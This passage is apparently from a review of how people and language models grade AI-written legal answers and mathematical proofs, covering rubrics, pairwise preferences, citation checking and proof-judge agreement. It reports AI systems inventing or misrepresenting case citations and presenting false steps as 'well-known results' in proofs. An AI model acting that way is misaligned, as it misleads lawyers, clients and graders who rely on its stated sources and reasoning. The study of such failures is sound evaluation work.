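GPT-5.4's scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" in 37 per cent of tasks with the deductions and 83 per cent without them. Yang and colleagues treat the lower figure as a failure to recover the intended order, but the deductions may have been correct. An answer twice as long has more room for false statements, and Harvey's rubrics also penalise excessive length and irrelevant material. If the "excellent" answers contained more fabrications, GPT-5.4 was right to mark them down, and the comparisons favoured the wrong answers. Nobody checked the deductions against the source documents, so they may equally have been mistaken.

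Removing the attorneys' own deductions hardly changed their ranking. For "excellent" against "intermediate", it raised the share of tasks in the intended order from 57 to 63 per cent. Either the attorneys found errors about equally often at every level, or they deducted too little to affect the ranking. If GPT-5.4's extra deductions were correct, the attorneys missed errors despite having an explicit criterion for them. An attorney could check whether those deductions were correct by comparing the disputed passages with the documents.

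### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

On any single criterion, the attorneys usually gave an "excellent" and an "intermediate" answer the same points (75.4 per cent of cases). The excellent answer earned more in 14.1 per cent of cases and less in 10.5 per cent. On a rubric with 15 equally weighted criteria, the excellent answer's net advantage is about half a criterion, which one careless mark can cancel out.

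The attorneys' scores in JudgmentBench were spread across the whole range, and most answers scored below the maximum, so the tasks had probably not become too easy. This was a reasonable concern because Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that the scores of general-purpose models rose from 60 to 90 per cent in about a year and a half.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that relative judgments are easier. An attorney may struggle to decide whether a memo deserves 14 or 16 points but see immediately that it is better than another. The second is that a rubric leaves out qualities that experienced lawyers value but find hard to list in advance, such as depth of analysis, strategic judgment and persuasive force.

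The study can't separate these explanations because it changed two things at once. Attorneys scored single answers with a rubric and compared pairs of answers without one. Having them also give single answers an overall mark out of 100, without criteria, would help separate the explanations. These marks should do as badly as the rubric scores if the difficulty is in judging an answer alone, but about as well as the comparisons if it is in what the rubric omits.

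The evidence so far is mixed. Comparisons had an advantage among junior attorneys as well as senior ones. Junior attorneys have less unwritten expertise to draw on, so this fits the view that comparisons are easier. But a review of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics found that 80 per cent matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness, which fits the view that the rubrics neglect depth and judgment.

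The similar rubric scores may also have been accurate. The same model wrote all three levels from the same source documents, and an "intermediate" answer may have contained most of the facts that Harvey required. If the extra thousand words in the "excellent" version mainly elaborated on those facts, a rubric that checks for completeness should give the two nearly equal scores. Neither method measures whether the elaboration makes the work better for a client.

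### What each method does with a fatal mistake

A comparison has no built-in way to fail an answer, so one of two answers wins even if both are wrong. Suppose two memos explain when a client's warrants, which give the right to buy shares at a set price, will expire. One is thorough and persuasive but gives a date a year too late, while the other is terse and correct. An attorney who doesn't check the agreement will probably prefer the persuasive memo. Another might notice the error and still prefer it because a date is easy to fix. Both attorneys choose the same memo, and a client who relied on it could lose the right to buy the shares.

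The persuasive memo would not earn the points for a criterion such as "states that the warrants expire on 30 June 2027". It might still win on total score, but the failed criterion would remain on record. A comparison would record the error only if the attorney noted it in a comment, and comments were optional in JudgmentBench.

The main argument for rubrics is that others can audit the grading. Nagl accepts the JudgmentBench result but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal grading that must be auditable, because a reviewer can check the standard, how the grader applied it and the final decision. Yang and colleagues also see value in rubrics for audits. In their own analysis, they could trace GPT-5.4's low scores for "excellent" answers to the deductions only because the rubric had recorded them separately. However, such an audit can't reveal an error that no criterion covers.

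Harvey has continued to invest in rubrics. Its newer benchmark has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 expert-written criteria, or roughly 60 per task, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). More criteria should cover more errors, but the medical experiments with planted errors suggest that the number of criteria matters less than whether they state the specific facts an answer must get right.

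Researchers can also combine the two methods. For most tasks in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), people with legal training write a rubric, a language model scores answers with it, and the researchers pair answers whose scores clearly differ. A person then checks each pair against the rubric, and the researchers keep only the pairs on which the person and the model agree. This removes many wrong labels while keeping a written standard. But if the person prefers the lower-scoring answer because the higher-scoring one contains an error that the model missed, the researchers discard the pair, and the benchmark loses the person's objection.

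## Law examiners, defensible answers and false authority

Law schools graded long written answers well before language models could produce them, so there is good evidence on how much examiners disagree. In a German study that Nagl reports, 15 or 16 examiners marked each of 15 scripts from a beginners' mock exam. The examiners had a sample solution but no scheme for allocating points. On the German scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average.

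The gap between the highest and lowest of 15 marks exaggerates how far two typical examiners differ. If the marks roughly followed a bell curve, two examiners picked at random would differ by about 2 points, which can still decide whether a weak script passes. In newer data from BenGER, a set of German case solutions that Nagl helped to build, three reviewers marked 45 answers without seeing one another's marks. Their intraclass correlation was 0.63, close to the 0.58 for a single professor in the 1968 American study.

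A written point scheme helps examiners agree. In another German mock exam, the spread between examiners was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one, although the figures come from two groups that may have differed in other ways. Examiners who share criteria still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently.

Some of these differences may not be mistakes. Law professor Eric Posner says in the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* that an exam probably has "a distribution of reasonable grades" rather than one objective grade. Posner and five colleagues tested whether language models could grade 205 student scripts from four American exams. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with the professors' grades of up to 0.93 when the model had a detailed rubric. Nagl gives the ranges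 as 0.78 to 0.93 with the rubric and 0.66 to 0.80 with only a general prompt.

When the team reviewed the largest gaps between the professor's grades and the model's, they found that both had made errors. The comparison therefore helped locate some mistakes that the professor had missed.

### Defensible answers and follow-on errors

A legal question can have more than one acceptable answer. Under German law, an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently, with weighty reasons. This protection, called the candidate's answer latitude, does not extend to the mark, so a weakly argued alternative can still earn fewer points.

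A rubric built on one solution can easily break this rule. Suppose an exam asks whether a buyer can claim damages. The rubric gives 4 points for discussing whether an exchange of emails formed a contract and 6 for calculating the damages. A candidate argues, defensibly, that there was no contract, so the question of damages doesn't arise. This candidate can get at most 4 of the 10 points. If the grader removes the second part from the total, the candidate can get 4 out of 4, which is full marks for less work. Nagl, who uses the same numbers in an abstract example, concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases, because marking the second part "not applicable" doesn't determine how many points the answer should be graded out of.

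Another option is to credit the argument whatever its conclusion, with a criterion such as "discusses whether the second email was an acceptance or a counter-offer". This is fair to candidates who reach a defensible alternative, but it can let more errors through. Unless another criterion covers the conclusion, someone who discusses the point well and then reaches an indefensible conclusion gets full credit.

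Follow-on errors create a similar conflict. Suppose a candidate chooses the wrong starting date for a limitation period, the time within which someone must sue. The rubric gives 3 points each for the starting date, the final date, whether the claim is in time and what the client should do. A grader who compares every step with the model solution would deduct 12 points for one mistake. Under the German rule against counting an error twice, the examiner would deduct only the 3 points for the starting date.

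If the same candidate also miscounts the years, the grader should deduct points for that too. But the model solution no longer shows what the final date should be, so the grader has to redo the calculation from the candidate's earlier wrong date. A grader who excuses everything after the first mistake will miss the second.

Nagl searched the literature up to October 2026 and found no study that tested an automatic grader of legal answers on either defensible alternatives or follow-on errors. The nearest evidence comes from BenGER, where a model graded each answer by comparing it with a reference solution. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the mean of the three human reviewers. Its grading differed most from theirs on presentation and on results that the writer reached by a different route from the reference solution, as one would expect of a grader tied to a single solution.

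A proper test would resemble the medical experiments with planted errors. Nagl proposes changing an early decision in an answer while keeping the later steps consistent with it. The score should then fall only as far as the examiner's rule allows, and the grader should still find a new error added to a later step. A second test would replace the expected solution with a defensible alternative and check that the answer keeps its credit.

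Benchmark designers can also avoid the problem by including only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, as Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) did in *Legal Research Bench*. This makes strict grading possible but, as they acknowledge, leaves out strategy, negotiation and other work that has no single correct answer.

### Professors who preferred the models' answers

When several answers are defensible, experts can instead choose the one they prefer, as the attorneys did in JudgmentBench. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, used this method for questions that first-year students ask about contract law. Sixteen professors from 14 American law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, submitted questions, from which the researchers selected 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors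 had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible.

Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. Their instructions set a target of about 90 words, based on the length of the professors' own sample answers. The professors then read pairs of anonymous answers written by others, and from each pair chose the one they would rather give to a student. They had no rubric and could not declare a tie.

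Across 2,918 choices, some of them between the two systems, the models' answers beat the professors' about 75 per cent of the time. Every professor preferred the models' answers overall, choosing them in at least 56 per cent of cases. Individual professors' answers won between 3 and 51 per cent of their comparisons with the models.

Professors could also flag any answer as harmful to student learning. On average, 3.5 per cent of the professors who read a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.1 per cent for an answer by a colleague. The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.0 to 39.8 per cent.

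These results can't show whether the professors sometimes preferred the less correct answer, because nobody graded correctness separately. The professors were told to consider accuracy, clarity and usefulness and make one overall choice. The harm flags are the closest substitute, and they also favour the models. But a professor might flag a correct answer because it would confuse a beginner, or leave a small legal error unflagged. The averages also don't show how the flags were distributed among the professors. A rate of 3.5 per cent could mean that every professor flagged about one answer in 28, or that about one professor in 28 flagged every answer.

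Gemini's advantage was at least as large on questions where a professor can most easily recognise a wrong answer. It won 77 per cent of comparisons on questions about what a case or statute says, and 74 per cent on hypothetical cases, where several answers may be defensible. But of the text features that Salinas and colleagues measured, length was the strongest predictor of a win. An answer one standard deviation longer, on a logarithmic scale, had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Length and the other features explained only part of the models' advantage.

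The professors' agreement with one another is clear evidence of a shared professional standard only for policy questions, which have no single correct answer. If two professors each independently chose Gemini's answer 76 per cent of the time, they would agree on about 63 per cent of pairs. They agreed on 77 per cent for policy questions and about 65 to 68 per cent for the other three types of question. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the professors applied a common standard, but they compare these figures with a minimum below 63 per cent.

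A few contracts scholars could test this directly by checking every legal statement in the professors' and the models' answers. This would take fairly little work, because the professors wrote only 153 of the answers and each is short. The choices professors have already made would then show how often they preferred an answer with an error to one without.

### Invented cases and misused ones

Legal answers also cite authority, and a false citation can be hard to spot in an otherwise persuasive answer. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, distinguishes fabrication, where the cited authority doesn't exist, from misrepresentation, where it exists but doesn't support the claim. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two attorneys over cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone can catch these fabrications by searching for the cases in a database.

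A database search doesn't reveal that a citation misrepresents a case. Verma gives the example of a court filing that cites a real decision, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the right volume and page, but attributes to it a sentence that the opinion doesn't contain. The case also concerns the right subject, so a grader has to read the opinion to discover the problem.

An answer may correctly report part of a real source and still claim too much. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day limit on filing an appeal. The rule contains that limit, but the claim is too broad because parties have 60 days in civil cases involving the federal government. A grader who read only as far as "30 days" would accept the citation.

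The best-known study of this problem in legal products dates from spring 2024. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and to GPT-4. The three tools search a legal database before they answer. The researchers labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then labelled the sources of the correct ones:

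| Label | Sources | Answer to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same-sex marriage?" |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Support the main claims | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right |
| Misgrounded | Don't support the main claims | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
| Ungrounded | None for the main claims | Yes, with no citation |

A criterion such as "states that the Constitution protects the right" would give all three answers the same credit. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. By this standard, LexisNexis's tool and one Thomson Reuters tool each hallucinated in more than one in six answers, and the other Thomson Reuters tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated in a third.

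In several of these answers, the cited case was real but had decided the opposite of what the answer claimed. For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The Supreme Court had held that receiving the collateral doesn't count as getting back part of the money. In another answer, the tool presented a company's announcement about its own policy as the court's ruling. The announcement does appear in the opinion, so a grader who only searched for the words would have found them.

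Three people with legal expertise labelled the answers by hand, with one person assigned to each answer. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and hadn't seen the earlier labels, relabelled 48 answers. The new labels matched the originals for 41 of the 48 (85.4 per cent), with a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for legal grading, but most answers had only one reader. Accurate but incomplete answers also counted as correct, so the hallucination rates don't count omissions.

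### Citation errors since then

Newer models have not consistently invented fewer cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent for the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 from late 2025. These are minimum rates because they cover only cases that don't exist and case names that don't match the reference, not real cases that a model misrepresented.

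The researchers also identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The problem extends beyond general chatbots. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Verma tested whether models could detect a bad citation when given the source. The test used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma altered some of them and gave 14 model configurations the passage with the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation specified one. The table shows the range across the models.

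| Change to the citation | Flagged in court opinions | Flagged in briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with an unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Replaced with another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| None (false alarms) | 4–44% | 5–52% |

Even with access to the source, models missed wrong pages, typically because the page concerned the same topic as the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms on court opinions but caught only 37 per cent of the wrong pages. GPT-4o caught 61 per cent but also flagged about a third of the sound citations. When told to check whether the cited page supported the claim, the models caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms.

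Some apparent misses may have been correct, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample disagreed with the intended labels 12 per cent of the time for court opinions and 16 per cent for briefs. A wrong page number is less serious than a misstated ruling. The result is most useful as evidence that models tend to accept a source on the right topic, since being on topic is also what makes a misused case persuasive.

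In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, models had to find the sources themselves. The researchers planted errors in excerpts from appellate briefs and added model-written case summaries, many of them false. GPT-5, with search tools and a free database of court opinions, found 84 per cent of the errors overall. It caught 95 per cent of altered quotations and 83 per cent of misrepresented rulings but only 53 per cent of wrong page numbers, partly because the database often lacks official page numbers.

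However, only 41 per cent of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. It wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct citations that were missing from the free database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged two thirds. A few of the flags on passages without a planted error were justified, as the system found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in briefs from before 2022, when language models were not yet in common use.

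### How two legal rubrics handle citations

Most rubrics can check whether an answer cites an expected authority, but it is much harder to write a criterion for an authority that nobody expected. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), lawyers wrote 500 legal tasks with 9,092 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. OpenAI's o4-mini grades answers against these criteria. In a test that also included finance tasks, its agreement with experts (kappa 0.60) was about the same as the experts' agreement with each other (0.59).

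Every PRBench criterion must contain all the information needed to score it, so if a criterion names the statute an answer should cite, the grader can check for it. The rubric's eight legal categories include legal accuracy and procedural correctness, but none specifically covers sources. An answer could cite the expected statute, add an invented case in support and lose no points.

Drozdov and colleagues, at the evaluation company Vals AI, added a separate source check. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions and an average of 9.4 yes-or-no criteria for each. An answer must meet every criterion to pass, because the attorneys judged them all necessary. An answer also fails if any web address it cites is invalid, even if it meets every criterion.

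Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 13 models, earned 85.4 per cent of the available points on average but passed only 42.9 per cent of the questions under the strict rule.

Across all models, 27.2 per cent of answers passed, and another 4.3 per cent met every rubric criterion but failed the source check. So about one in seven answers with a perfect rubric score failed the source check. An answer could fail without a false citation. In one case, Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority, and a broken link to a real case would also fail the check.

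GPT-5.4 applies the criteria. Drozdov and colleagues compared its marks with those of three attorneys on 341 criteria. It agreed with the attorneys' majority 87.4 per cent of the time, while pairs of attorneys agreed with each other 83.4 per cent of the time. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4 passed about 17 per cent of the criteria that the majority had failed, a figure that leaves out objections only one attorney raised.

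The comparison with attorneys covered the criteria but not the source check, which is also narrower than the one Magesh and colleagues did by hand. An answer fails the check if a link is invalid or doesn't lead to the authority named, but an answer with a working link to *Robers* would pass even if it stated the opposite of what the Court held. The grader would catch that error only if one of the attorneys' criteria covered the point.

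## Graders of competition and benchmark proofs

A mathematical proof leaves less room for reasonable disagreement than a legal opinion, because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. But most benchmark proofs are in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to check them and may miss an invalid step.

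### A right answer from an invalid proof

If a problem asks for a number or a formula, the cheapest way to grade a solution is to look only at the final answer. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give an example of what this misses. It comes from their benchmark IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. The problem asks for every function g on the real numbers that is strictly increasing, takes every real value and satisfies:

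g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for every x

OpenAI's o3 tried a straight line, g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the equation gives:

a²x + ab + b = (a + 20)x + b

The two sides match only if a² = a + 20 and ab = 0, so a is 5 or −4 and b is 0. For the function to be increasing, a must be positive. The model concluded that g(x) = 5x is the only solution.

The answer is correct and so is the algebra, but the model had ruled out only other straight lines. A proof must also rule out every curve, which takes a few more lines. The equation forces g(0) = 0, so applying g, or undoing it, never changes a number's sign. If one starts from any number and applies g repeatedly, each new term equals the last term plus 20 times the one before it. Every such sequence has the form:

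nth term = A × 5ⁿ + B × (−4)ⁿ

The second part shrinks more slowly than the first as we go backwards through the sequence. If B were not zero, the terms would eventually alternate in sign, which is impossible. So B is zero, and each term is 5 times the one before.

In 2025, models often wrote solutions that would earn full marks from a grader who checks only the final answer but few or no points from an olympiad examiner. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that o3's score on contest problems with short answers fell by almost 30 per cent when a valid proof was also required. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only 8 per cent, although the two models had similar scores on the answers alone.

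### Scales, pass marks and fault labels

Olympiad examiners give each solution 0 to 7 points, using a rubric that lists the points for partial results. Most solutions are either essentially correct and get 5 to 7 points, or get 0 to 2. For IMO-ProofBench, Luong and colleagues reduced the scale to four main grades: 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for none. Their human experts could still give any whole number of points from 0 to 7.

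Researchers have to choose a pass mark to turn points into a pass or fail, and in all three studies described here, a proof can pass with known faults. Dekoninck and colleagues pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, requires 6, so a proof worth 5 points would fail. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, grade university-level proofs from 0 to 1 and pass those with at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the explanation.

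A single mark also doesn't show what went wrong, so graders in IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level problems, give 0 to 3 points for progress and fill in eight labels. Four are for mistakes (incorrect logic, invented results, calculation errors and conceptual errors) and four are for merits (understanding, a correct result, insight and usefulness). With these labels, a grader could record that o3's answer about the function g had both a correct result and incorrect logic.

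### The judges of the Open Proof Corpus

The Open Proof Corpus, released in June 2025, contains 5,062 proofs by six language models, covering 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen judges graded the proofs over four weeks. All had competed at the IMO or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw a reference solution if one existed, but not the name of the model. They labelled 43 per cent of the proofs correct.

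The researchers and judges wrote the grading rules together:

| A proof can still pass if it | A proof fails if it |
|---|---|
| makes a small calculation mistake that is easy to fix | leaves out heavy algebra, even if it explains the method |
| misses a special case that is easy to settle | extends a pattern without proving that it continues |
| skips a step that follows with little thought | calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious |
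| | relies on a theorem that a quick search doesn't find |

The rules on the left allow some errors by design. This is reasonable because a competent reader can repair them, but graders may disagree about which errors are easy to repair.

More serious errors can be just as small, such as one reversed inequality sign. In one proof, DeepSeek's R1 had to show that a quantity was at least 2. It concluded this from the facts that the quantity was at least 3 − S/3 and that S was at least 3. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often for questions unrelated to geometry, at points where it seemed to be stuck.

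Two judges graded about 10 per cent of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4 per cent of these. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate p, the probability that a judge gives the wrong verdict. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they make mistakes independently:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5 per cent. But if a flaw is so well hidden that every judge misses it, both judges wrongly pass the proof, and their agreement lowers the formula's estimate of p. If 5 per cent of the proofs had such a flaw, the judges could still agree 90.4 per cent of the time while each was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

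The project's coordinator, an experienced judge, reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Clearer instructions would not have prevented these. An error rate of 5 per cent understates the effect on the labels. The judges split on 9.6 per cent of the double-graded proofs, so in about 4.8 per cent of cases a randomly chosen judge would pass a proof that the second judge fails. Since only 43 per cent of proofs passed, roughly one passing proof in nine would fail with a second judge, assuming the double-graded proofs were typical. Most proofs had only one judge, and the researchers later trained a grading model on the labels.

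Judges could mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for fewer than 3 per cent of the proofs. Disagreements were over three times as common, so in most cases a judge who missed an error probably did not suspect one.

### Model-written lists of possible faults

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving judges a short summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, with a list of possible faults. The researchers told the model to look for any issue, however small, to list at most the four most serious, and not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

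A judge given such a summary might check only the steps it lists. To test for this bias, Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often o4-mini's own verdicts matched the judges' before and after the judges began receiving summaries. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

This conclusion is too strong. The test could detect a large shift in the judges' verdicts towards o4-mini's, but the researchers don't report the figures, and the group of proofs from before the change was small. If it contained 400 proofs, and o4-mini matched the judges about 84 per cent of the time, as it did in a later test, the test could easily have missed a shift of three percentage points. The researchers also refined the instructions and added harder problems during the project, which could have lowered agreement and hidden a rise.

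The result is also hard to reconcile with the judges' impression that the summaries helped. Agreement between the judges and o4-mini should have risen if o4-mini pointed out real errors that the judges would have missed, because the judges would then have failed more of the proofs that o4-mini failed. It should also have risen if the judges relied on o4-mini's list and overlooked everything else. Either both effects were small or the test was too weak to detect them.

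Researchers could test this better by planting errors in proofs and giving the summaries to a random half of the judges. They could then see whether judges with a summary caught more of the errors it mentioned, and fewer of those it left out, than judges without one.

The errors that o4-mini misses are especially important because it also wrote nearly a third of the proofs. It correctly judged 81.3 per cent of its own proofs and 83.1 to 86.9 per cent of those by three other models, although these differences are within the margin of error. The researchers withheld the summaries when they had o4-mini select the best of several proofs.

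### Agreement on the result, but less on the logic

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) was first released in September 2025, and its 2026 version has 77 problems. The mathematician who contributes a problem also writes a sample solution and grades the models' answers. To test the grading, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 43 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of judgments.

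| Merit | Agreement | Mistake | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 93.7% | Invented results | 74.4% |
| Understanding | 81.5% | Conceptual mistake | 74.0% |
| Usefulness | 75.9% | Calculation mistake | 70.4% |
| Insight | 68.9% | Incorrect logic | 66.7% |

Graders can judge the end result by comparing it with the sample solution, but they agree that the logic is wrong only if both notice a bad step and consider it a mistake. If each grader reported incorrect logic in 40 per cent of answers, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, they would agree 52 per cent of the time by chance, so agreement of 66.7 per cent would give a kappa of only about 0.31. When one grader reported a logical error, the other would do so 58 per cent of the time. An expert will therefore usually recognise a wrong result, but whether a proof loses marks for an invalid step may depend on who grades it.

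Errors in model-written proofs are also hard to spot. Schmitt and colleagues report that models typically add just one false claim or simplifying assumption, often presenting it as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so a reader who compares their proofs may wrongly take the agreement as a sign that the step is valid.

Graders gave the same progress score in 56.2 per cent of cases. Schmitt and colleagues describe agreement on progress as high, at about 90 per cent, but they count scores one point apart as agreement. Two graders choosing at random from the four possible scores would agree by that measure 62.5 per cent of the time.

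Some disagreements were false alarms. The second person to grade a solution sometimes failed it because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. The people who wrote the problems know their subjects better, so the official grades are probably more reliable than these figures suggest. But each official grade comes from one person, whose oversights normally go uncorrected.

### Where experts and automatic graders differed

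In November 2025, Luong and colleagues compared human and automatic grades for 840 solutions, one by each of 14 models to each of the 60 IMO-ProofBench problems. Their automatic grader used Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. The models' average human and automatic grades correlated at 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. But an average can be accurate even if individual grades are not, because a missed error in one proof can offset an overly harsh grade for another. The most common disagreements were between 0 points and 1, which both mean the problem remains unsolved.

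In one solution, the automatic grader accepted a false step that the expert had caught. The expert gave the solution 0 out of 7. The problem concerns four positive numbers for which twice the sum is at least the product. The model correctly noted that the sum is also at least four times the fourth root of the product. It then concluded that eight times the fourth root is at least the product. This doesn't follow, because knowing that two quantities are both at most twice the sum doesn't establish which of them is larger. For example, twice the sum of 100, 1, 1 and 1 is 206, which is more than their product of 100, but eight times the fourth root of 100 is only about 25.

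In another case, the automatic grader was too strict. A solution that took a new approach to a geometry problem relied on a lemma that was false as written because it left out a condition. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked, so the expert gave the solution 6 out of 7. The automatic grader gave it 0.

Luong and colleagues also say their grader shows potential to catch details people might overlook, but they give no example or count. They could test this by showing experts what the grader flagged and asking them to recheck the proofs.

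A larger comparison used IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs that experts had graded for Luong and colleagues. Grayzel had three inexpensive models regrade them with a reference solution, but without the rubric for the individual problem. The experts had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659. Grayzel's reported rates imply these results for two ways of combining the models' verdicts:

| Rule for passing a proof | Experts' passes that also pass | Experts' fails that pass |
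|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three models pass it | 311 of 341 | 107 of 659 |
| All three models pass it | 265 of 341 | 45 of 659 |

Letting any one model block a pass cut the number of wrongly accepted proofs by more than half, but it also rejected 46 more proofs the experts had passed. Under this rule, about one pass in seven still went to a proof the experts had failed. Some of these passes resulted from the scoring scale rather than missed errors. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, so they had to round a proof worth 4 points down to 1 or up to a pass.

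Some model graders were far more lenient than human experts. For QEDBench, mathematicians revised rubrics drafted by GPT-5.2 Pro to match their own standards. Forty-eight experts then graded proofs of 272 university-level problems. Gonzalez and colleagues report that the experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 per cent. The model must therefore have passed at least about 70 per cent of the proofs that the experts failed.

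### Missed errors and differences in severity

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) measured how well experts agree with one another. Three people who had graded graduate mathematics read five models' proofs for 11 problems in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. They compared each proof with a reference solution, scored it 0, 0.5 or 1, and classified its main fault as an invented theorem, the right method applied wrongly, the wrong method or an unfinished argument. Each expert then turned the scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect.

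| Experts | Kappa, plain prompt | Kappa, prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Agreement between the experts and a GPT-4o grader averaged a kappa of 0.50 with the plain prompt. The kappa values are imprecise because each prompt had at most 55 proofs. The experts also decided for themselves whether half marks counted as correct, so a low kappa may reflect different standards as well as missed errors.

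Long proofs made grading harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,976 words per proof with the plain prompt and 7,611 with the step-by-step prompt, compared with 243 and 310 for GPT-5. The experts told Nader and colleagues that they had trouble finding the core argument in Gemini's answers.

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 30 students' proofs for a five-part question from a computer science course. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant graded each answer with the course's rubric. They gave the same mark for solution quality in 130 of 150 cases (86.67 per cent), and 17 of the 20 disagreements concerned the third and fourth parts. The researchers found that disagreements often arose because one grader had missed an error.

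A grader built from OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with the graduate assistants only 67.33 per cent of the time. When they disagreed, the grader had often identified the mistake correctly but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also took marks off when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, or used a different approach from the instructor's solution.

Mahinpei and colleagues had to go back to the students' answers to find out whether one grader had missed an error or both had seen it and weighed it differently, because the marks alone don't show which happened.

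Human graders also agreed closely in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where two of them gave exactly the same mark to 82 per cent of 50 student answers. The mean squared difference between their marks was 0.18, which is consistent with a one-point difference on each of the other nine answers. No model matched the experts' marks exactly more than 38 per cent of the time. But graders who agree this closely can still miss the same error, as referees have done with published research proofs.

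## Research proofs that passed expert review with faults in them

Research proofs are harder to grade than olympiad solutions because few people know each subject well enough to judge them. A group of mathematicians runs the First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. In the second and third of its three rounds in 2026, experts refereed the solutions much as they would for a journal, and the project published their reports. In those reports, the referees noted many faults in solutions that they still passed because the grading rules required it.

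### A proof that OpenAI withdrew

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions on 5 February for the first round. Each question's author had a proof of about five pages or less. Anyone could submit an attempt, and the organisers set no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and shared its attempts on 14 February. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five proofs as probably correct. It also withdrew the company's earlier view that its proof of problem 2 was probably correct. OpenAI had been collecting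 feedback from experts, but it doesn't say whether any of them had approved that proof.

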